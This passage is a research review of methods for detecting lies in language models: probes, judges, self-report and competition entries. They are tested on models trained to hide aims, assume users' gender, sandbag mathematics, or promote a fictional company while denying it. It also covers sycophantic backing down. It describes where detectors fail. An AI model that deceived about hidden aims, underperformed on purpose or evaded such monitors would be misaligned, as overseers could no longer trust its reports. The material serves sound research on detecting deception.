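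Since the training data included such reasoning, the model might just have learned to write it. To check, the researchers asked questions that don't mention the belief but depend on it. For example, the French translation of "I went to the bakery" has a different verb ending if the speaker is a woman. The models trained to believe they knew the user's gender used that gender in 60% of such cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. On new mathematics problems, the underperforming models reasoned about doing badly 94% of the time.

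For comparison, the researchers built a set of about 5,000 trivia answers in which prompts told models to be honest or gave them a reason to lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and used 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They tested four detectors:

- *A judge.* GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation and the chain of thought, and rates from 0 to 10 how sure it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
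- *Apollo's probe.*
- *The Did-You-Lie probe.* The researcher asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the "yes" or "no". Its training data consist of honest and dishonest answers about which country a city is in.
- *Unrelated questions.* The researcher asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie. A classifier uses the probabilities of the two replies and needs no activations.

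All four detectors did better on more capable models when the lies came from prompts. On the trained models, the three detectors other than the judge did much worse. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
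| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe has a balanced accuracy near chance but an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its failure is due to the threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and that setting evidently didn't suit questions about a model's secrets.

They also gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the prompt about the user's gender. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions again scored about 0.5, so neither can detect this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

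The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. The researchers warn that this is partly due to how they chose the lies. They kept a lie only if the chain of thought revealed the belief, and the judge reads the chain of thought. If a model's reasoning didn't reveal the belief, the judge would have much less evidence. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, the judge scored only 0.53.

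The paper concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence. The test may even have been too easy, because nobody trained the models to evade the detectors. Proving that a model holds a secret belief also requires some way to detect the lie, so the lies that are hardest to detect are hard to include in a test set.

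*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, reports better results on seven of these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 150,000 conversations, mostly with lies that contradict something earlier in the text. They added an eighth model, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. After each denial, they appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The self-report baseline uses the model's own probabilities for the two replies. The table shows the AUROC and the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags 2% of honest replies.

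| Hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Probe, lies caught | Self-report, AUROC | Self-report, lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 35% |
| Praises itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 43% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 74% |
| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 6% |
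| **Median of all eight** | 0.91 | 40% | 0.91 | 39% |

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean the probe catches more lies. The probe has a higher AUROC for the model that praises itself than for the one that assumes the user is a woman, but it catches 17% of the first model's lies and 48% of the second's. Self-report needs no training and does about as well as the probe overall, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over *Did you lie?* comes from the larger training set. The probe in the table is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, yet a set of ordinary linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90.

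The Bird Labs model gives the best evidence that a probe can detect more than the topic of a reply. It has the secret aim only when its prompt labels the user a business customer. The researchers trained it to behave like the original model with free-tier users, so the same denial should be honest when made to them. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free-tier users.

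### Detectors that read only the text

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran Aletheia's Quest, a competition for lie detectors. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families. Detectors in one track had access to the models' activations, while those in the other could only read and continue the conversation, with help from a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The table gives the AUROC on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three families.

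| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' probe, averaged over the reply | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Organisers' probe on a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with access to the model's internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

EleutherAI's team led for most of the month, but a team from Groningen overtook it on the last day. In its text-only detector, the judge first answers the user's question without seeing the model's reply. The judge then rewrites the reply as a list of claims and decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time. Access to the model's internals added little. The version with this access gave equal weight to the judge's verdict and the model's own verdict on its conversation. It used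 a linear probe only for tool-using conversations in which the judge found no claim to check.

This detector is largely a fact-checker. It works on lies about common knowledge because the judge and the other model have presumably learned the same facts, but it would also flag honest mistakes. If the other model lied about a hidden aim, or about results that only it had access to, the judge would have no facts to check the claim against.

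Judges can detect lies better than chance even when all the replies are identical. EleutherAI's team took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie only for the first 60. Three judges had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question predicted which replies were lies better than the judges did, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models tend to know the same things, so the judges could guess from the question whether Gemma knew the answer.

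A probe could succeed in the same way by responding to how familiar the question is. A test of lie detectors should therefore include a baseline that is given the question but not the reply.

After the competition, the team ran five linear probes on its collection of 28 kinds of deception. Each probe worked very well on some kinds but did significantly worse than chance on at least one. The team also criticised the competition's data because the organisers' judge had nearly solved Iris before anyone entered, and because most of the lies were false claims that a reader could check. In long tasks, a model may instead mislead by leaving things out of its report.

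### Ranked attention heads and sycophancy

All the probes above either are dense or use every autoencoder feature. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) ranked individual features in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B the TruthfulQA questions and then expressed doubt about each answer. They ranked the attention heads by how accurately a probe on each one detected whether the model had abandoned a correct answer.

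The best heads were few and mostly in the middle layers. They attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's apology. Shifting their activations away from the sycophantic direction lowered the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Random shifts to heads gave 45.1% in Gemma and 42.7% in Llama. In Gemma, probes on the residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate, but shifting the residual stream had little effect on sycophancy.

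Genadi and colleagues compared these heads with the ones that *Inference-Time Intervention* selects for truthfulness. The two lists of 32 heads shared 32% of their members, and the directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Shifting activations in the truthful direction made Gemma's answers more accurate but didn't stop it from backing down under pressure. Genadi and colleagues conclude that truthfulness and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

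The steering result supports this better than the overlap does. Gemma 3 4B has 272 attention heads, so two random lists of 32 would share about four, but these two lists share about ten. We would also expect a negative cosine if sycophancy were partly the opposite of truthfulness, since the sycophancy direction points towards caving in and the truthfulness direction points towards the truth.

It is also uncertain whether these replies are lies. Genadi and colleagues recorded the model's first answer to each question only once and didn't check whether it would give that answer consistently. A model that backs down may have been unsure in the first place, as in Ying and colleagues' test of sycophantic lies. It may also have taken the user's doubt as evidence.

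### What dense probes imply for ranked features

The problems with training data should affect rankings and dense probes alike. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when a reply obeys an instruction and 0 when it doesn't. If 90% of the honest replies and 20% of the lies obey, the neuron's truth score is 0.7, although the neuron has nothing to do with truth. If half of each group obeys, its score is zero. The questions that von Klinski and colleagues added to their training data would help a ranking for the same reason they helped a probe.

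The accuracies don't carry over in this way. A short list of features discards information, so it may do worse than a dense probe on the same lies, but it could do better on a new kind of lie if the selection leaves out a misleading feature. A ranking can also use features from every layer, while Apollo's probe and the Did-You-Lie probe each use only one. Ranked neurons could therefore exceed those probes' AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies.

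Features selected on factual errors are unlikely to work on lies without changes. If hallucination neurons respond to missing knowledge, they should be inactive when a model lies about something it knows. Ferrando and colleagues' feature for known names might be more useful when compared with the model's reply. If the feature is active but the model says it has never heard of the person, the denial is suspicious. This comparison wouldn't reveal a hidden aim, and the model might recognise a name without knowing the fact in question.

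The institute has released its trained models, so researchers can test ranked features on them. They would need to rank the features on one set of hidden behaviours, test them on another, and compare the results with self-report.
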